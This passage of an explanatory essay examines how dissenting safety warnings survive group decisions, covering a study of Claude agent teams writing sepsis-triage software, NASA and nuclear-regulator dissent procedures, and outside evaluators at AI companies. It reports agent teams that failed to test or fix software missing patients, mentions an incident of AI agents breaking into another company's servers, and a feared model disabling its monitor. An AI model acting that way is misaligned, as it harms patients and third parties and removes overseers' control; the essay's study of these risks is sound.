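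Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when using the consensus system, while most groups became more moderate with the diversity system. Students also rated the diversity system higher for bringing in new arguments and making it easier to disagree with the dominant view. These results fit the idea that searching for agreement can amplify an existing majority, but Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and four groups are too few to support a stronger claim. The study also had no groups without AI, and more moderate opinions are not necessarily more accurate.

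The diversity system would probably not have helped the welding specialist. It created the missing viewpoints by sorting survey respondents into clusters, so it could represent a common opinion that was absent from the room. Like Polis, it would not pick out one person's unusual fear.

### Safety leads in teams of AI agents

In teams of AI agents, a warning can be lost because each agent attends only to its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

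Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. Even perfect software would have missed half the cases if it kept to the budget. The experiment therefore measured how an agent or team balanced safety against cost. In the ordinary teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. With the Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for these teams' software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

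| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |
| Single agent | 24 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any colleague's work. Having a safety lead helped on average, but the effect was uneven with two of the models. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably close it either.

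Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. However, the AI model that looked for them in the transcripts already knew how each run had ended, so hindsight may have influenced its judgements, even though it had instructions to quote evidence for each one.

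The combination also worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. An independent ethics lead helped teams using Claude Opus 4.1 on a third task, writing consulting proposals. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models might respond differently.

The sepsis score counts only misses, so software that treated everybody would get a perfect score, at $4,000 a patient. A safety lead on the tank board could likewise prevent every leak by never approving a tank. The researchers recorded cost separately and aimed to match a single agent's balance between misses and cost, which is a reasonable target only if that balance is good.

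The ordinary teams did not have to reach agreement, so their failures can't be blamed on consensus-seeking. Their failures are more like the Columbia case, in which nobody with the authority to order photographs took charge of assessing the damage. In another version of the sepsis experiment, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do, but that did not close the gap either. Authority to act may therefore matter as much as a channel for raising concerns. On the tank board, the welding specialist would have that authority if she could order a scan herself, without first persuading nine colleagues that the seam needs one.

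## Rules that keep dissent on the record

Few organisations would let the welding specialist order a scan on her own authority. Usually, the most she can get is the right to object in writing and receive an answer from someone senior. That right can stop her colleagues from overruling her without giving reasons or leaving her objection out of the report, though it can't make them agree with her. Four written procedures differ a good deal in how much of this protection they provide.

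| | NASA formal dissent | Nuclear regulator's differing professional opinion | Dissent in a US intelligence estimate | Minority statement by an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Anyone who seriously disagrees with a decision | An eligible employee or contractor | An intelligence agency | A member, if the body allows it |
| Who must answer | Higher managers, up to the Administrator | A senior official, then another on appeal | Nobody | Nobody |
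| Does the decision wait? | The definition promises a timely review, not a pause | Not automatically | No | No |
| Is the dissent published? | Not routinely | Sometimes, after a review | Inside the estimate, which is usually secret | Usually, with the report |
| What protects the dissenter? | A ban on retribution and suppression | A ban on reprisal by managers or colleagues | The agency signs it, not the analyst | No general rule |

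### Appeals inside NASA and the nuclear regulator

A formal dissent at NASA is an appeal to a higher manager. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the dissenter thinks is against the agency's interests and important enough for senior managers to review promptly. The dissent can rise level by level to NASA's Administrator, and the agency's independent technical authorities guide it through the process.

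NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides from before the agency renamed the procedure in 2020, requires a dissenter to have a sound rationale and to ask specifically for the dissent to be recorded and resolved. Remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" do not qualify. These requirements keep mere differences of taste from reaching senior managers, but they also exclude the modest doubts that go unspoken in a cascade. A formal dissent also requires a decision to oppose, and the Starliner doubters had none until NASA settled on a plan.

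In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the next shuttle launch. They feared that foam would break off some unmodified parts of the fuel tank and damage the shuttle beyond repair. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, explaining that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor left their objections on the record but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could get home. The shuttle returned safely, which is weak evidence about who was right.

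That dissent was rejected rather than buried, and it did Scolese no obvious harm, since he became NASA's acting Administrator in 2009. But both men already held senior posts whose purpose was to raise such objections. Junior staff may not know how to escalate a dissent. In a decision memo, NASA (2018) approved a plan to tell people how to do so, which suggests that some were unsure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for objecting to drafts and to settled positions. Employees assigned to review a document can file a "non-concurrence" while it is still in preparation (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin' at the NRC*). Once the agency has taken a position, any eligible employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" against it. Under these procedures, the board's specialist could object before the recommendation was final, and again if she saw the photographs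 only after the tank had started.

Under the rules the NRC (2023) approved, a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the dissenting opinion. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies then decides, and must give the dissenter the reasons. If the decision requires follow-up work, the official sets completion dates. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's Executive Director for Operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners. A manager can act as a surrogate for a dissenter who doesn't want to deal with the decision-maker directly.

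The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, or about 42 weeks in total. If the specialist is right that the tank has a one-in-ten chance of leaking in a year, it would have about an 8% chance of leaking before she got a final answer. The 2023 rules added a rapid resolution process. They also call for senior officials to act as appropriate on a dissent that appears to be of immediate safety significance, but this helps her only if someone accepts that the danger may be immediate.

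In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used the procedure to warn about a rare disaster. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that essential equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults that geologists had recently reassessed. The NRC disagreed, saying that earlier studies of a larger fault already covered shaking that strong. It rejected his appeal in September 2014 and released the file. Peck lost and the plant ran throughout, but the NRC addressed his reasons, and outsiders could read both sides.

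Several reviews have examined whether NRC staff can use these procedures safely. The agency's inspector general audited the programme in 2000, and NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002) examined its effectiveness again. The 2023 revision drew partly on a 2018 internal study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) described a workshop at which former commissioners, managers and staff spent one of four sessions on improving the differing-opinion and concurrence processes. A ban on reprisal evidently does not settle the matter, since a manager who gives a dissenter duller work rarely has to record the reason.

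### Dissents in estimates and advisory reports

A national intelligence estimate is a joint judgement by US intelligence agencies, written for the president and other senior officials. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text. Since 2004, US law has required the Director of National Intelligence to make sure policymakers hear about disagreements between analysts. However, the right to add a dissent to an estimate belongs to agencies, so a lone analyst must persuade her own agency before any reader learns of her doubts.

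In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the evidence was inadequate. It doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and deferred to experts at the Energy Department, who thought the tubes were probably for something else. But the Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. After the US-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted it.

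The bureau was objecting to a false alarm, whereas in most of the examples so far a minority sees a danger that the majority dismisses. A right to dissent protects both kinds of objection, which is an advantage over rules that only make it easier to raise an alarm. The bureau did, however, go along with the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The dissent stayed on the record, but the public did not see all of it. The government also issued an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that October. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that this paper did not name the agencies that had disagreed and left out one dissent, about drones. Readers were told that "some" specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes, but not that these specialists included the government's own experts on uranium enrichment. A procedure that protects dissent in one document therefore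 also needs a rule about summaries of that document.

Members of advisory bodies usually have weaker rights. The main US law on federal advisory committees requires detailed minutes of what members discussed and concluded, but does not give members the right to publish a minority report. Each body can set its own practice, and practices differ among the US health panels, Ireland's assembly and the international AI report.

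Richard Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report shows how useful a member's own statement can be. Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle, threatened by his own account to take his name off the report unless it included his observations. In the appendix, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers.

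The shuttle program lost two shuttles in its 135 flights, so those figures can be checked. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been. Few written warnings about rare disasters can be tested so clearly, and this one could be tested only because Feynman had published the numbers.

### Warnings inside AI companies

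In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators may hear what employees fear and be able to tell others, though they do not represent dissenting employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, which should make them easy for a worried employee to find.

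In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

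Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. But that team had relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written, whereas the later team had seen far more sensitive material. Evaluators who learn more secrets will probably have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. Readers of the November report know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

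In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, on varying terms. A team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will spend four months at the company, while Transluce, another research group, has a six-week pilot. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, but Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar it from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

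Those terms make it harder for an employee to give a warning. Suppose an engineer believes there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model will disable the software that monitors it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if OpenAI has not approved her in advance, Apollo must involve the company before speaking with her substantively. Her employer will then know that she approached the assessors. Apollo can publish what she tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

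The assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have found her concern. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Requiring independent proof protects readers from rumours, but one employee's judgement may be most of the evidence for an unlikely danger.

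The assessors arrived soon after a dispute that may have made employees more careful about talking to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within its norms and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact with METR during an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. He said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

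Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. But the effect on other employees may be the same either way. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the safest choice is to have none. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whoever is right.

Whistleblower law can also protect people who raise warnings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be protected. The law covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal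 authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR.

The largest developers must also let employees make disclosures anonymously through an internal channel, send monthly updates to each employee who makes one, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

| Route | Who receives the warning | What they can do |
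|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Outside evaluators | Publish conclusions, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Outside evaluators, with OpenAI brought in first if it has not approved the employee | Publish what OpenAI confirms or they can prove |
| Anonymous channel under California law | The company's officers and directors | Stop or delay the work |
| Disclosure to the authorities | The Attorney General or a federal agency | Investigate, and penalise breaches of the law |

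Only the anonymous internal channel carries the engineer's own warning directly to people who can stop the work. Those people may want it to continue, and three months is a long time if the model is due for release next week. The authorities are independent, but a one-in-ten chance of disaster may not break any rule they enforce. Evaluators can't stop the work, but their public conclusions can put pressure on people who can. An engineer with a serious fear would do best to use the internal channel and keep a copy of her submission, in case she later needs to show a regulator when the company knew of the risk.

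### Objections to keeping a record

Managers can ignore a dissent even when it is on file. The United States invaded Iraq despite the State Department's doubts, and Griffin launched the shuttle over two written objections. But Griffin and the NRC had to respond to a named person's argument, and both gave reasons that others could examine, whereas nobody had to answer the dissent in the Iraq estimate. The remedy is to require a signed reply that gives reasons, before the decision takes effect where time allows. A manager determined to go ahead can still write a poor reply, but will be on record as its author.

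Dissent might also become routine, as waivers did at NASA. The reviewer whose objection multiplied the odds of a defect by 16 objected to only 5% of sound tanks. If she starts objecting to 40% of them to protect herself from blame, her objection doubles the odds, and a sensible manager will stop paying attention to it.

The available figures suggest that organisations receive too few formal dissents rather than too many. An NRC chart shows no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees. These low numbers do not prove that staff were afraid, since they may have settled most disagreements by talking, as the NRC asks in its rules, but they give little reason to make filing harder. NASA's demand for a sound rationale should also discourage trivial filings.

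The worry that minority reports weaken a body's authority is harder to dismiss. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott found in *Courting the Public* (2009) that people were more willing to accept a US Supreme Court decision if it was unanimous. A company that wants to avoid a costly precaution can also quote the one member of a panel who thought it unnecessary.

A panel's unanimity is good evidence of agreement only if its members could have dissented. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that a panel fully agreed and that someone had a serious objection. If objectors publish a minority report 80% of the time, the absence of one should raise the reader's confidence in full agreement to 83%. If they do so only 5% of the time, it should raise that confidence to just 51%. A body that discourages minority reports may therefore look more authoritative while telling readers almost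 nothing about whether its members agree. If it publishes objections, it can state how many members shared each one, so that readers don't mistake one dissenter in ten for an even split.

Publication could also frighten people into silence. In the *Crying wolf* experiments, people were less willing to warn when the public would know their names, and someone who expects her warning to appear in a newspaper may never write it down. This is a good reason not to publish names automatically but a weak reason not to keep a record, because the decision-maker can read a dissent in full while the public gets a summary, or gets the full text later. The NRC decides separately whether to release each file. Anonymity also has drawbacks, as the South Korean juniors found. The specialist should therefore be able to choose whether her name is disclosed outside the room, but someone inside it has to be able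 to question her.

### What to write down

A dissent that consists of the word "no" tells a later reader very little. The welding specialist's entry could fit on half a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feared event | The seam splits and ammonia reaches the town within a year of start-up |
| Probability | One in ten; the other nine reviewers say about one in 10,000 |
| Evidence | Attached photographs of a mark on the weld; no other reviewer has examined it |
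| What would change her mind | An ultrasonic scan: about one in 1,000 if it finds no crack, one in two if it finds one |
| Review date | Before start-up, or at the first shutdown if the board goes ahead without a scan |

Naming the event and a period lets people check later whether the event happened. It also protects the warning from the kind of merging that changed participants' meaning in the Anthropic project. An editor can still shorten "the seam splits and ammonia reaches the town" to "concerns about weld quality", but readers can compare that with the original.

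The dissenter's probability estimate lets a manager judge whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost of a precaution. It also shows whether the dissenter disagrees with her colleagues' estimate or finds the risk unacceptable even at their estimate.

Requiring dissenters to give a number can make their warnings easier to dismiss. Boisjoly had no precise figure the night before the Challenger launch, and a form that required one might have given his managers another reason to reject his warning. A range such as "between one in five and one in 50", with a sentence explaining its basis, should be enough.

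The entry on what would change her mind gives the board a way to test the disagreement, and it also exposes careless estimates. If she would raise her estimate of the risk of a leak to 1 in 2 after a bad scan and lower it to 1 in 1,000 after a good one, her present estimate of 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance that the scan will find a crack. Colleagues who accept that a crack would mean even odds of a leak, but put the present risk at 1 in 10,000, must put the chance of finding one at no more than 1 in 5,000. A crack is therefore about 1,000 times as likely on her view as on theirs, so one scan could give the board more evidence about who is right than decades of safe operation.

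The specialist's colleagues should fill in the same line. If they can't name any result that would make them delay the start-up, she will know that better evidence won't persuade them and she should take the matter to someone above the board.

The review date guards against the forgetting that Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer expect after a group agrees. The specialist may have left by the first shutdown. Whoever is in charge then should have to read her entry alongside the board's written reply, order the scan or explain why not, and set the next review date.
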